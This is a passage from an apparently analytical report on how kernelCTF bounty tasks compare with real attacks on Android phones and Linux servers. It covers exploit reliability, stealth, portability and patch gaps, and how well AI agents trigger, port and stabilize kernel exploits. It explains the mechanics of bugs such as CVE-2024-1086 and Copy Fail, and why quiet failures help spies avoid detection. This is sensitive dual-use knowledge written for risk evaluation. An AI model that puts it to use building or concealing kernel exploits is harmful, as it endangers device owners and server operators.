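Reachability probably rules out more bounty bugs than these defenses do. In the description Schaumann posted, the researcher estimates that only about ten of the roughly 130 bugs exploited in kernelCTF, or 8%, are candidates for rooting Android, explaining that many Linux bugs are in modules that Android never loads. This is one researcher's rough count, but Shehada and Qian's results support the same conclusion, since their agents failed to trigger most bugs from an app but exploited nearly half of those they could trigger.

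Benchmark developers could test for the missing skills without using phones. Upstream Linux supports CFI on the x86 processors that bounty machines use, and developers can turn off helper programs with the same setting Android uses. If an AI solved the usual tasks on such a kernel, that would show it can complete an exploit without the two final steps that phones block most consistently.

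## Reliability, stealth and portability on real targets

A spy needs a phone exploit to work nearly every time, go unnoticed, and run on whichever phone the victim owns, so an exploit that gets past a phone's defenses once may be of little use. KernelCTF tests reliability to some extent, but it doesn't test stealth and barely tests portability.

| Demand | What an attacker wants | What kernelCTF checks |
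|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The exploit works on nearly every attempt | At least 90% of runs for a bonus, or 70% to qualify on the mitigation instance |
| Stealth | Neither the victim nor an investigator notices, even if the exploit fails | Nothing |
| Portability | The exploit works on many devices and kernel versions | Only the kernel builds that Google hosts |

### How Google measures reliability

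An automated script runs each submitted exploit repeatedly on the kernel it was written for and counts how often it captures the flag. If at least 90% of runs succeed, the researcher earns an extra $10,000. Google sets no minimum success rate for the basic LTS reward, so an exploit that works one time in ten can still earn $21,337. Google gave the bonus automatically to valid entries that captured the flag before September 8, 2023, so a bonus from the program's first three months doesn't show that the exploit was reliable.

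Some exploits that are less than 90% reliable may also pass, because Google allows a reasonable number of re-runs. Suppose a check consists of ten runs. An exploit that works 80% of the time has a 38% chance of succeeding at least nine times. With three checks, it has a 76% chance of passing at least one.

The 70% reliability rule on the mitigation instance is probably meant to exclude exploits that succeed by luck. An exploit that ignored the instance's random caches might still work about once in 16 runs.

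Google's rules don't require the machine to be busy during these runs, although other programs can disturb the memory layout an exploit needs. *Take a Step Further* reported success rates near 100% for its memory-filling technique on idle systems, especially with use-after-frees. It also noted that an attacker targeting a busy server can watch the workload and wait until late at night. A spy whose victim has just opened a link usually can't wait for the system to become less busy.

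Other contests use different standards. In a 2026 Zero Day Initiative contest, the first contestant to compromise a target wins its prize, so contestants have a strong reason to be ready early and less reason to perfect an exploit that already works.

### Chained stages and repeated attempts

A kernel exploit that earns Google's bonus can still be part of a chain that fails often. If an attack needs three exploits that each work 90% of the time, and the stages fail independently, the whole chain works about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). For the chain to work 90% of the time, each stage would have to work about 96.5% of the time.

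Repeated attempts help a lot when failure is harmless. If an exploit works 70% of the time, an attacker with three independent tries has a 97% chance of success. But a failed kernel exploit often crashes the phone, and the attacker loses their foothold in the browser. To try again, they have to get the victim to open another link and then repeat every earlier stage.

An exploit that usually fails quietly can therefore be better than one with a much higher success rate. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of working, a 79% chance of doing nothing and a 1% chance of crashing the phone. The attacker can keep trying until the exploit either works or crashes the phone, and it will work 20/21, or about 95%, of the time. An exploit that works 70% of the time and otherwise crashes the phone gets only one attempt, unless the attacker can start over after a crash.

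AI-written exploits follow the same pattern. Shehada and Qian tested each of their agents' 17 Android exploits ten times, each time on a freshly started virtual phone. Seven worked every time, either because they didn't depend on lucky timing or because they checked how memory was arranged before changing anything and so could retry safely. A kernelCTF exploit can also retry within a single run, so Google's bonus to some extent rewards exploits that fail without causing a crash.

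### What a crash costs

A spy whose exploit crashes the target can lose the exploit. *Pspray*, by Lee, Kwak and colleagues, calls stealth an attacker's most vital consideration because failed attempts reveal information about the attacker. It reports an average success rate of 56.1% for exploits of kernel heap bugs, which include most use-after-frees. That figure dates from 2023, and techniques have improved since.

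In the Serbian case from December 2023, crash logs led Google to the Qualcomm driver and probably to the bug. If the exploit had worked without crashing, Google might not have looked there.

Suppose that every failed attack crashes the phone and that one crash in ten leads investigators to the bug. The table shows how many successful attacks a spy could then expect at each level of reliability before losing the exploit.

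| Success rate | Chance that one use exposes the bug | Expected successes before exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 23 |
| 90% | 1% | 90 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 990 |

The spy would probably do worse than these numbers suggest, because investigators can also detect a successful attack and developers may fix the bug for other reasons. But the numbers show why a buyer might pay much more for 99% reliability than for 90%. Google pays the same $10,000 for both, so a bounty researcher has little financial reason to improve an exploit past 90%.

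Google's prices are therefore a poor guide to what reliability is worth to a spy. *Automating Kernel Vulnerability Discovery and Exploit Generation*, a survey of research on kernel exploits, describes reliable exploits as highly valuable and often traded on the black market because they can compromise important targets covertly. A bounty researcher gives up that secrecy by publishing the exploit, so Google and black-market buyers aren't paying for quite the same thing.

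Some attackers can tolerate crashes. Police who hold a seized phone can restart it and try again without the owner noticing. However, a restart may make some data inaccessible until someone enters the PIN, and a returned phone may still contain logs. The Samsung version of the GhostLock exploit, which worked about once in 37 attempts, would be too unreliable for an attack through a web link, but someone who had the phone and could run programs on it could leave the exploit running repeatedly overnight.

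Criminals who attack many servers can also accept some failures. With ordinary accounts on 500 neglected servers and an exploit that works 70% of the time, a gang would gain root on about 350. The other 150 might crash and alert some administrators, but a ransomware gang will announce itself to its victims anyway. A gang that has broken into one company and wants to copy its data before announcing itself has more to lose, because a crash on an important server could lead staff to investigate and lock the gang out.

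In a cloud service, a kernel crash can also stop other customers' containers on the same machine, and the provider is likely to investigate. Surveillance vendors' customers can probably tolerate the fewest failures. Some sent one-time links to only tens of people, and a targeted journalist or activist may know whom to ask for help if their phone keeps restarting.

### What attackers add to a working exploit

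*Exploit Engineering*, a talk by Halbronn, Plaskett and Adams about attacking the Linux kernel, treats reliability and scalability as a separate topic from exploitation techniques. The three worked in a group at the security company NCC Group that develops exploits professionally, and one aim of the talk was to explain the difficulties of going beyond a proof of concept.

The documented attacks on Android phones show signs of this extra work. Wintego had separate versions of its exploit for older and newer phones, while NSO Group's needed little adjustment between devices. The attackers who used the sound bug tested their write before relying on it, and Cellebrite's USB adapter may have been identifying the phone's kernel as it ran one exploit after another.

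These cases suggest that operators want an exploit that can recognize its target and check its own progress. They don't show what success rate a buyer would insist on. They also come from attacks that somebody noticed, so undetected exploits may be more carefully built.

Attackers also need the phone to keep running after they gain root. Most exploits damage some kernel memory, and unless the attacker repairs it, the phone may crash minutes or hours later. A kernelCTF researcher doesn't have this problem, because an exploit that reads the flag and then crashes the machine has still captured the flag.

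Shehada and Qian's test is stricter, because it counts a crash as a failure. The agents' Bad Epoll app never passed, because the exploit also damaged another part of the kernel, which made later system calls hang. Even this test doesn't cover stealth. An app could fill the system logs with errors and still pass, and the test requires the app to switch off SELinux's restrictions for the whole phone, a change that security software could look for.

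### Moving an exploit to another kernel

A kernelCTF researcher knows exactly which kernel the exploit will run on and can download a copy to test against. Google asks researchers to submit a separate folder for each target build and to explain any fixed positions in the kernel that the exploit relies on. These positions usually change from one build to the next, so an exploit that works on one kernel may crash another that has the same bug.

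The bounty gives researchers some reason to adapt their exploits, since one bug can win on several instances, as it did for KAIST Hacking Lab. But they only have to adapt an exploit to a few known kernels, whereas a surveillance vendor may have to support dozens of phone models, each with several software versions.

Some kernels can also interrupt their own code partway through to run another task, which gives attackers more chances to exploit race conditions. According to Zero Day Engineering's *Linux Kernel — Acronyms and Terms Glossary*, the kernelCTF target doesn't do this, which rules out some races that are possible elsewhere. An attacker may therefore be able to exploit bugs that no bounty researcher could exploit on that target, and may have to redo the timing of a bounty exploit for a different kind of kernel.

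AI is already good at adapting exploits. Shehada and Qian had agents adapt each of the 17 exploits to the newest vulnerable version of the same kernel branch and to a neighboring branch, and all 34 attempts worked. The typical cost was $11.59 for the same branch and $32.51 for the neighboring one, where agents often had to replace the kernel objects or code fragments that the exploit used.

A few difficult cases cost far more, which raised the averages to about $65 and $183. At those prices, a vendor could adapt an exploit to 50 kernels for roughly $3,000 to $9,000, probably much less than it would pay a specialist for the same work. The agents had the source code for each new kernel and a virtual phone to test on. A vendor could usually arrange something similar, but might have to buy physical phones.

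These results don't measure how reliable the adapted exploits are, because the ten repeated trials were all on the original kernels. GhostLock shows how much less reliable an exploit can become when moved to another phone. In Shehada and Qian's trials on real Pixels, the only two failures involved the same bug on a Pixel 9, where differences in timing and task scheduling made the exploit fail.

Whether an exploit works can also depend on how the attacker launches it. For another bug, an agent gained root by running a program through Android's debugging connection. When the agent packaged the same attack as an ordinary app, the app's memory was arranged differently and the exploit stopped working.

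### The CVE-2023-6702 exploit

AI may also be able to make exploits more reliable. The best-known example is in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave AI systems 41 V8 bugs that developers had already fixed and measured how far each system got toward a complete exploit. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an almost deterministic way to exploit one of these bugs, CVE-2023-6702, so success hardly depended on luck.

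The public exploit had depended on luck. Lee and Yun (2024) explain in *From the Vulnerability to the Victory* that the bug made V8 treat a random number as the address of an object. The number had about a million possible values, and the attacker couldn't choose it. Lee and Yun therefore filled the memory it could point to with suitable objects, so it would often point to one. They also ran the attack inside embedded pages from another domain, where a crash didn't affect the main page.

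Google's bounty for V8 exploits requires a success rate above 80% and an average running time below five minutes. Retrying an unreliable attempt can produce an exploit that meets this standard, because a crash in an embedded page does little to set the attacker back.

Mythos Preview removed most of the luck from the attempt itself. Seunghyun Lee, who co-wrote *ExploitBench*, had discussed the same approach with the original exploit's author, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that the AI carried it out "cleanly and flawlessly" without public information about the technique. This is good evidence that an AI can redesign an exploit to make it more reliable, which is harder than adjusting the timing of an existing one. In the announcement for Bugcrowd, David Brumley, the other co-author, still placed the model below the best human experts.

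ExploitBench's overall scores are much weaker evidence of reliability. Its grader runs each submission three times with different memory layouts and gives credit for a step only if all three runs succeed. An exploit that works 70% of the time would pass 34% of the time, but the AI can submit as often as it likes, and five submissions would raise the chance of passing at least once to 88%. Lee and Brumley say the benchmark doesn't measure whether an exploit would work when the attacker is unsure of the browser version or when memory is in a different state.

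### Can AI do the same for kernel exploits?

The V8 result is encouraging for an attacker who wants a reliable kernel exploit, but luck is harder to remove in the kernel. A web page controls much of what happens in its own process, so an exploit there can arrange memory with little interference. The kernel serves every program on the phone, and any of them may take the freed memory the exploit needs or disrupt its timing. A failed attempt is also usually worse for the attacker, because it can restart the whole phone.

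Shehada and Qian's results are more direct evidence. Twelve of the 17 exploits worked in at least 80% of trials from the start. The researchers asked the agents to improve the other five, and three of those reached at least 80%. One went from 40% to 100% for $7.76 in model costs. One of the two that fell short was still at 30% after the agent had spent $305, because background network activity kept disturbing its timing. The least reliable exploit worked in only 10% of trials, partly because its timing window was shorter than a millionth of a second.

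Ten trials are too few to show that an exploit is reliable enough for a cautious spy. An exploit that works in all ten could still have a true success rate as low as 69% (the lower end of the exact 95% interval). Confirming a 99% success rate would take hundreds of trials, which an attacker could easily run on virtual phones.

People could also improve reliability systematically before AI agents took up the work. In *Playing for K(H)eaps*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) combined known techniques for stabilizing Linux kernel exploits, and the combination outperformed professional researchers' stabilization work by 67.86%. An AI that knows these techniques and can test them repeatedly should be able to do much of the same work.

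Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a similar division of labor in a 2026 attack on Chrome. The first complete chain wasn't reliable enough, so the team worked on it on and off for a couple more weeks and raised its reliability to about 100%. The researchers gave Claude and Codex a reliability target, let them tune the memory arrangement, and checked the result. The STAR Labs researcher, who was working with a kernel race condition, still found human judgment crucial for fine-tuning.

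AI will probably improve reliability and portability sooner than stealth, because an agent can easily measure the first two. It can run an exploit a hundred times overnight and count the crashes, or try it on another kernel and check whether it gains root. Finding out which log entries or leftover files an investigator would recognize is much harder, and neither kernelCTF nor Shehada and Qian's test gives the agent a reason to try.

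## Attackers' use of bugs that are already patched

KernelCTF accepts exploits for bugs that Linux developers have already fixed, and even its zero-days have a fix by the time Google pays for them. The published exploits therefore can't harm anyone who has installed the latest updates. But kernel fixes often take months to reach Android phones, and some phones never get them, so the existence of a fix is a weak reason to dismiss the exploits as exercises. Many servers also stay unpatched for a long time. A better reason to doubt that the exploits represent real attacks on servers is that criminals may prefer simpler bugs than the ones bounty researchers exploit.

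### How a fix reaches a phone

A fix for an Android kernel bug starts with upstream Linux developers or with a chip maker such as Arm. The phone maker has to merge it into its own version of the kernel, test it on each model and, in some regions, get approval from mobile carriers. The owner then has to install it. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, uses the term "upstream patch gap" for the first part of this delay, when a fix exists but the companies that sell the product haven't included it yet.

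Google can update a few parts of Android directly through the Play Store, but not the kernel. For everything else, it publishes a security bulletin and relies on phone makers to release the fixes. Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer* (2025) explains that phone makers traditionally received a private copy of the bulletin about 30 days before it was published, so that they could prepare.

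That head start helps less with upstream kernel bugs, because Linux developers publish their fixes openly and an attacker can read one on the same day as a phone maker. The researcher who watched for new netfilter fixes in 2024 was testing this, and OtterSec described the result as "0day-like capabilities".

### The Mali bugs of 2022

In June 2022 Jann Horn began reading Arm's Mali driver, prompted by a Mali bug that attackers had exploited on the Pixel 6. Within three weeks he had found five more exploitable bugs. Arm fixed them in July and August and published the corrected driver. Project Zero waited another 30 days, then made the details public.

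In November, Beer (2022) reported that every Mali phone Project Zero had tested was still vulnerable, and that no phone maker's security bulletin mentioned the bugs. Three of the five bugs let an app keep using pages of memory after the driver had freed them, which can give an attacker control of a page table in a few steps. The bugs had been public for roughly two months while phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi and others had no fix. Several people also told Project Zero that the bugs matched ones already for sale to attackers. Beer calls this anecdotal, but if it is true, buyers could still use those exploits after Arm had fixed the bugs.

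Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023), a review of the 41 zero-days that defenders detected in 2022, concluded that n-days can work as zero-days on Android. One of its examples is CVE-2022-38181, another Mali bug, which Man Yue Mo reported to Android's security team in July 2022. The team marked it "Won't Fix" because it affected only certain devices, and passed it to Arm. The review dates Arm's fix to October, two months later than Lecigne did. Attackers were exploiting the bug by November, but Android's bulletin didn't include it until April 2023.

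The fix for CVE-2022-22706 took even longer to reach Android's bulletin. Arm released it in January 2022, when attackers were already known to be exploiting the bug, but it didn't appear in the bulletin until June 2023, 17 months later. In between, attackers used the bug in the chain against Samsung's browser.

Delays like these make it hard to say which bugs are zero-days. Google counted the Binder and epoll bugs as zero-days because nobody had identified the upstream fixes as security fixes that Android needed. It was less sure about CVE-2022-38181, since Arm had published a warning. The distinction is useful for keeping records, but a phone with no update available is vulnerable either way.

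A known bug can suit a spy better than a zero-day. If investigators catch an exploit for a public bug, the spy loses at most a few months of use. Using known bugs also lets the spy save zero-days for targets who update quickly.

### Changes to disclosure and updates in 2025

Project Zero has tried to shorten the upstream gap by warning phone makers earlier. In a trial that Willis announced in July 2025, the team publishes a notice within about a week of reporting a bug. The notice lists the company that received the report, the affected product and the 90-day deadline, but no technical details. Phone makers can then ask their suppliers about the fix. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed bugs reported only days before.

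The list covers only Project Zero's reports. Big Sleep, its joint project with Google DeepMind, joined the trial but has a separate issue tracker. Neither the list nor that tracker covers the much larger number of Linux fixes that come from other people, many of which nobody has identified as relevant to phones.

A 2025 change to Android's security bulletins may have lengthened some delays. Google used to put every fix that was ready into the next monthly bulletin. Now the monthly bulletins mainly cover bugs Google considers high-risk, such as those that attackers are exploiting, and most other fixes wait for March, June, September or December. The July 2025 bulletin was the first in a decade to list no bugs, while September's listed 119.

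If fixes become ready at random times, they wait an average of half a month for a monthly bulletin and a month and a half for a quarterly one. The new schedule could still help some owners, because phone makers that struggled to test a large batch every month may manage four a year. Android Authority also warns that details of the quarterly fixes could leak to attackers, because phone makers now see them several months early and tens of thousands of engineers at dozens of companies have access to them.

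Google's definition of high-risk depends on real attacks, so a kernel bug that researchers have exploited only for a bounty might not qualify. Its fix could then take the slower route even though a working exploit is public.

Google doesn't seem to be following the quarterly pattern strictly. 窓の杜's *Androidに四半期に一度の大規模セキュリティ更新* (2026), from a Japanese software news site, counted 180 fixes in September 2026, as expected for a quarterly month. But 窓の杜's *2026年11月のAndroidセキュリティ情報、216件の脆弱性* (2026) counted 25 in October and 216 in November, which should have been a small month. One possible reason is the number of bugs that AI now finds. GrapheneOS developers say that these have completely overwhelmed Google and that the bulletins list bugs two to four months after the fixes ship. The developers aren't neutral, because they make a competing version of Android, but the November total is consistent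 with a backlog.

### Current delays on phones

The following table shows how long some recent bugs were public before a phone maker or Android released a fix. Only BigWave is a kernel bug, but the others went through the same update process.

| Bug | Became public | Fix released | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolby audio decoder, on Samsung phones | October 15, 2025 | November 12, 2025 | 28 |
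| Dolby audio decoder, on Pixels | October 15, 2025 | January 5, 2026 | 82 |
| BigWave driver, on Pixels | September 19, 2025 | January 6, 2026 | 109 |
| SQLite database software, in Android's bulletin | June 27, 2025 | June 1, 2026 | 339 |

The first three rows come from Project Zero's account of its Pixel 9 chain. Anyone who read the team's reports in the autumn of 2025 knew about both bugs in the chain months before Pixels had a fix for either. Google initially rated both bugs as moderately severe, although together they were enough to take over the phone.

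The SQLite case is a single example chosen by a critic, Divested, whose *Android Patch Gap Absurdity* (2026) describes such delays as close to normal. GrapheneOS shipped the fix to its users in September 2025, so the delay was technically avoidable.

Patch times have also improved somewhat. Google fixed the Pixel 10 video driver bug 71 days after a Project Zero researcher reported it. This was the first time an Android driver bug reported by that researcher was fixed within 90 days.

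Owners of older and cheaper phones wait longer for patches. *Google issues Android security updates* (Arntz, 2026) reports that the October 2026 fixes covered Android 14 and later, while figures from the previous year showed about four in ten devices running Android 12 or earlier. Samsung updates some supported phones, including the Galaxy S22 series, only once a quarter.

A kernel exploit that works on a phone keeps working if the phone gets no more updates. But such a phone has an old kernel, which may not contain recently introduced bugs. KernelCTF's LTS instance runs recent kernels, so some of its exploits rely on code that these phones never received. Bugs that went unnoticed for years, such as GhostLock, are more useful against these phones.

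### How long a known bug stays useful

If a target receives a fix G weeks after it becomes public, and an attacker needs T weeks to turn the fix into an exploit, the attacker can use the exploit against that target for G − T weeks. In this table, the Pixel figure is the 181-day median that Shehada and Qian measured, and the server figure is invented.

| Target | Fix arrives after (G) | Useful life if the exploit takes 6 weeks | Useful life if it takes 1 week |
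|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Pixel | 26 weeks | 20 weeks | 25 weeks |
| Server with monthly updates | 4 weeks | None | 3 weeks |

A faster exploit developer gains only a quarter more time against the Pixel, but an exploit for the server is useful only if it is developed quickly. So AI that can quickly turn a patch into an exploit would increase the risk to well-maintained servers more than to phones, which are exposed for months anyway.

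KernelCTF researchers often have to finish an n-day exploit within a few weeks of the fix to win on the LTS instance. An exploit finished in three weeks would be usable on a typical Pixel for about another 23 weeks, provided that it could work there. An attacker who waited the recommended 30 days for the published version would still have about five months. These numbers are rough because Shehada and Qian's median comes from only eight cases, but the patch gap would have to be several times shorter to make the bounty's n-days useless against Pixels.

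For phones, then, the age of the bugs is not a good reason to dismiss kernelCTF. Reachability and missing drivers are much better ones.

### CVE-2024-1086, from bounty machines to ransomware

The clearest case on servers is CVE-2024-1086, the nftables bug. A firewall rule gives each packet a verdict, such as accept or drop. A drop verdict can carry an error code, and nftables didn't check that code properly. A user could therefore write a rule that made the kernel drop a packet and free its memory, but then treat the result as "accept". The kernel kept processing the packet and later freed the same memory again, an error called a double free.

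After a double free, the kernel may allocate the same memory for two uses at once. Notselwyn, the researcher who found the bug, used this to take over a page table with a variant of Dirty Pagetable. The exploit changed only data, so it did not need to redirect the kernel's execution.

Linux developers fixed the bug in January 2024, and Notselwyn published the exploit with a long explanation that March. The explanation's abstract, reposted in inks' *Flipping Pages* (2024), gives a success rate of 93% to 99% on the hardened kernels of kernelCTF's mitigation instance. The notes to the code, *CVE-2024-1086*, report a rate of 99.4% on kernelCTF systems and that the exploit works on most Linux kernels from version 5.14 to 6.6, including those of Debian and Ubuntu.

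The exploit may be far less reliable elsewhere. In *nf_tables*, a set of personal notes, the tester 0xpthree warns that it freezes the target "more often than not". They were using Kali Linux, a system for security testing, and don't say how many times they ran the exploit, so we can't put a number on the difference. Still, a gang that downloaded the code and ran it unchanged might have crashed many of the servers it was trying to take over.

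Administrators could protect a server before patching it. Advice posted on Openwall (2024), a security mailing list, included removing nftables if nobody used it, turning off user namespaces, and installing a kernel monitoring tool that stopped the published exploit at its last stage. Another suggestion was an unofficial patch for AlmaLinux, a free relative of Red Hat Enterprise Linux. The post appeared two weeks after Notselwyn's explanation, so some servers apparently still lacked a convenient official fix after the exploit became public.

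CISA added the bug to KEV on May 30, 2024, about two months after the exploit came out. SOC Prime's *CVE-2024-1086 Vulnerability* reports that in late October 2025, 21 months after the fix, CISA confirmed that ransomware campaigns had used the bug. ThaiCERT's *CISA Warns of Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability Exploited by Ransomware Gangs* (2025) traces the vulnerable code to February 2014.

CISA hasn't said which gangs used the bug, when they used it, or whether they used Notselwyn's code. The dates are consistent with criminals either copying the public exploit or writing their own from the patch. Copying seems more likely to me, because a free exploit with a full explanation was available.

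The bug also shows how changes to the bounty can remove relevant tasks. Google has since removed nftables from the LTS instance. InfoconDB's *Clash, Burn, and Exploit* summarizes a talk by a team that rushed to finish an exploit just before the removal and was the last to beat that instance through nftables. An AI benchmark built only from newer LTS entries would therefore contain nothing from nftables, where ransomware gangs found a bug they could use.

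### Dirty Pipe and CVE-2023-0386

Other bugs that attackers have used on Linux servers take much less skill to exploit. Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847), made public in March 2022, let any user change the kernel's in-memory copy of a file they were only supposed to read. An attacker could use it to alter a program that runs as root, without refilling freed memory or finding kernel addresses.

CVE-2023-0386 was a bug in OverlayFS, which combines several folders into one and is common in container software. Linux lets some programs run as root no matter who starts them, but ignores that permission on file systems that an ordinary user controls. The bug let an attacker copy such a program, with its permission intact, to a place where the permission would take effect.

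CISA listed Dirty Pipe in April 2022, within two months of its disclosure. It listed the OverlayFS bug in June 2025, more than two years after developers had fixed it. Neither bug was in the earlier partial KEV count of 15 bugs. Adding both would raise the share in core kernel code from 73% to 76%. That would slightly increase kernelCTF's apparent coverage of what attackers use, but would be misleading about the skills involved, because neither bug resembles a typical kernelCTF task.

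### Copy Fail

In 2026 researchers found a family of bugs that resemble Dirty Pipe. The first was Copy Fail, CVE-2026-31431, which researchers at xint.io found with help from AI and disclosed on April 29. They advertised a 732-byte exploit that would give root on every major Linux distribution.

*Copy Fail and Its Descendants* (Rice, 2026) explains how the bug works. The kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory, in the page cache, and reads from those copies rather than from the disk. A mistake in the interface that gives programs access to the kernel's encryption functions let a program write four bytes outside the area meant for the results. An attacker who could read a file could pass in its cached pages, so that the four bytes were written to the kernel's copy of the file. They could repeat this until they had changed as much of that copy as they needed.

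The original exploit changed the cached copy of su, a standard program that runs as root. The copy on disk stayed the same because the kernel didn't detect the change. This makes the exploit simple, but it isn't stealthy and it has side effects. Until the machine reloads the original, any other user who runs su may get root, and software that depends on su can crash.

Other people then published their own versions. Rice, who works at the security company VulnCheck, counted more than 300 on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that fewer than 15% added anything of substance. Most were copies, some with colored text. The useful ones included versions for older releases of Python and translations into other programming languages. Criminals need such changes to attack neglected servers that run old software.

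Attackers have used Copy Fail, according to UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker*, a list that the university's security staff keep. The list gives no details of the attacks, so we don't know how many there were or who carried them out.

### Dirty Frag

Dirty Frag is a pair of bugs in networking code that also let a user change cached files. One, CVE-2026-43284, is in the code for IPsec, a system for encrypting network traffic, and gives the attacker another four-byte write. The other, CVE-2026-43500, is in the code for a protocol mainly used for a network file system. It writes eight bytes at a time, but the attacker can't choose them directly. The kernel produces them by decrypting what is already in the file, so the attacker has to try many keys until one gives the right bytes.

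Hyunwoo Kim reported both bugs privately at the end of April and agreed with the kernel's maintainers to keep them quiet until May 12. But patches were already visible on a public mailing list, and another researcher independently reported the problem. On May 7, the day maintainers merged the patches, someone else published an exploit for the IPsec bug that included a way around Ubuntu's restrictions on user namespaces. Kim then released the details of both bugs.

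Almost no server could have had the fix by then, because Linux distributions still had to build and test new kernels, and administrators had to install them and restart their machines. An exploit used that evening would technically have been an n-day, but it would have been almost as effective as a zero-day.

The Dirty Frag patch then made an old flaw, Fragnesia, exploitable. William Bowling of the V12 security team disclosed it on May 13, and administrators who had patched Dirty Frag within days were vulnerable again. Rice writes that the time between a Linux fix and a working public exploit has shrunk from weeks to hours. At that speed, even a careful administrator would be exposed for a while after every serious bug.

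It is unclear whether attackers have used Dirty Frag. UW–Madison's tracker lists it as not exploited, which conflicts with a report from Microsoft. The tracker can't settle the question, because it has a single entry for Dirty Frag and Fragnesia and no stated criteria for changing a "No" to a "Yes".

### What criminals reuse

The next table compares these bugs with Bad Epoll, which earned one of kernelCTF's larger rewards. The second column shows whether an attacker has to arrange the kernel's memory, the main skill bounty tasks exercise.

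| Bug | Must arrange memory? | Known link to kernelCTF | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty Pipe | No | None | In KEV |
| CVE-2023-0386 | No | None | In KEV |
| CVE-2024-1086 | Yes | Exploit works on its machines | In KEV, with ransomware use |
| Copy Fail | No | None | UW–Madison's tracker |
| Dirty Frag | No | None | Conflicting reports |
| Bad Epoll | Yes | Won a reward | UW–Madison's tracker |

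Attackers seem to have used both bugs that require arranging memory and bugs that don't. Three of the five bugs with fairly clear evidence of use didn't require it, but I chose these bugs because they are well known, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often attackers use each kind.

If UW–Madison is right about Bad Epoll, attackers have exploited a bug that had earlier earned a kernelCTF bounty. That would be more direct evidence of reuse than CVE-2024-1086 provides. But the tracker entry doesn't describe an attack or name a source, and the exploit is difficult to adapt, as its author found on the Pixel 10. I would want a second report before relying on the entry.

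A criminal with several bugs to choose from will probably pick one like Copy Fail. Its exploit doesn't depend on where anything is in the kernel, so one script can work on many distributions without adjustment. It doesn't have to win a race or leave the kernel's memory damaged, so it should crash fewer machines. The criminal also doesn't need to understand it. An exploit for a use-after-free often has to change with every kernel build, and a gang without a kernel specialist may not know why it has stopped working.

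Simple bugs don't stay useful everywhere, though. They attract a lot of publicity, so administrators who ignore most kernel updates may still install the fixes for them. Criminals then need another exploit that works on the machines they have reached, and this could be a bounty exploit. CVE-2024-1086 may have been useful to ransomware gangs for this reason, since it affected kernels that had long ago received a fix for Dirty Pipe.

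Criminals don't always use an exploit after it is published. All nine entries in UW–Madison's tracker had public exploit code, and only two were marked as exploited. Some of the others affect few machines. PinTheft, for example, needs a networking module that only Arch Linux, among common distributions, includes by default. For the rest, attackers may already have had something better, or nobody may have noticed the attacks.

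Bounty tasks probably give too little weight to simple bugs. kernelCTF's rules don't exclude them, but researchers who start from crash reports will rarely come across a bug like Copy Fail, which doesn't have to crash anything. An AI that is bad at arranging memory could still find or adapt such a bug, so a low score on kernelCTF tasks would be poor evidence that it couldn't help a criminal get root on a server.

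### When a server attack needs a kernel exploit

Attackers often get root on a server without touching the kernel. The web application they broke into may already run as root, or they may have stolen an administrator's password. They may find a password in a configuration file, or an account allowed to run commands as root.

Attackers can also become root through bugs in ordinary programs. PwnKit (CVE-2021-4034) was in a tool that most Linux distributions install by default, and it let any local user become root. CVE-2025-32463 was in sudo, the program that administrators use to run commands as root. Both are in KEV. Exploiting them is much like exploiting the simple kernel bugs and doesn't require knowing how the kernel manages memory.

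Some attackers don't need root. They can mine cryptocurrency from an ordinary account, or copy a customer database through a hacked web application that has access to it. Ransomware gangs more often want root, because it lets them encrypt every file, switch off security software and delete backups.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how many server attacks depend on a kernel exploit, but a rough calculation shows why the share could be small. Suppose that attackers break into 1,000 Linux servers and start with an ordinary account on 600 of them. They want root on 300 of those 600, and on 200 of the 300 they can get it through a password, a careless setting or a bug in another program. They need a kernel exploit on the other 100. If half of those lack the fix for a suitable known bug, an n-day exploit gives the attackers root on 50 servers, or 5% of those they broke into,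 while a zero-day that worked on every kernel would give them root on all 100.

These numbers are invented, and the result could easily be several times higher or lower. It would be much higher for containers, because an attacker who is root inside a well-configured container still can't control the machine, and passwords or careless settings are less likely to help them gain control. The shared kernel is then one of the few ways out, as it was for everyone who successfully attacked Google's container service under kCTF.

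## What AI systems have done on bounty tasks and on live kernels

In February 2026, researchers reported that AI agents could use just over half of 100 kernelCTF bugs to crash the Linux kernel. By October, an OpenAI system had searched the current kernel for new bugs and written root exploits for 948 of them. Only 21 root exploits worked in kernelCTF's environment, which has less code to attack than an ordinary server. The newest results therefore suggest a greater threat to ordinary Linux machines than bounty tasks alone would, but they don't cover most of what spyware vendors attack on phones.

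### Triggering kernelCTF bugs from their fixes

An attacker who starts from a published fix first has to work out how to trigger the bug. *Patch-to-PoC* tested whether AI agents could do this. Of the 116 kernelCTF cases available in late November 2025, the researchers kept the 100 that had a fix in upstream Linux and a vulnerable kernel that would boot in their virtual machine. They gave each agent only the fix. The agent could read the kernel's source code, run programs on the virtual machine and inspect the kernel with a debugger. It had no web access and up to ten hours per bug.

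The better of two setups, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, triggered 56 of the 100 bugs in its first run, and repeated runs raised the success rate to 64%. An attempt took 19 minutes and cost $4 on average, so each bug triggered in the first run cost about $7. The success rate stayed above 50% for bugs disclosed after the model's training cutoff, so the agents weren't just recalling published exploits.

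This was a large improvement on earlier systems. In the semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, only one team solved the Linux kernel challenge, and the final had no kernel challenges.

Still, an attacker gains little from a crash, and the researchers' kernels crashed more readily than ordinary ones. The researchers' kernels included KASAN, a memory error detector that reports a bad access as soon as it happens. On an ordinary kernel, the same program might have no visible effect. The researchers' kernels also used syzbot's settings, which turn on many features, so some of the programs might not trigger anything on a kernelCTF machine or a phone.

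The agents that Jang and colleagues tested often got stuck at the next step, obtaining a primitive. An agent that obtained one could greatly help an expert, who might finish the exploit by hand.

### ExploitGym's kernel tasks

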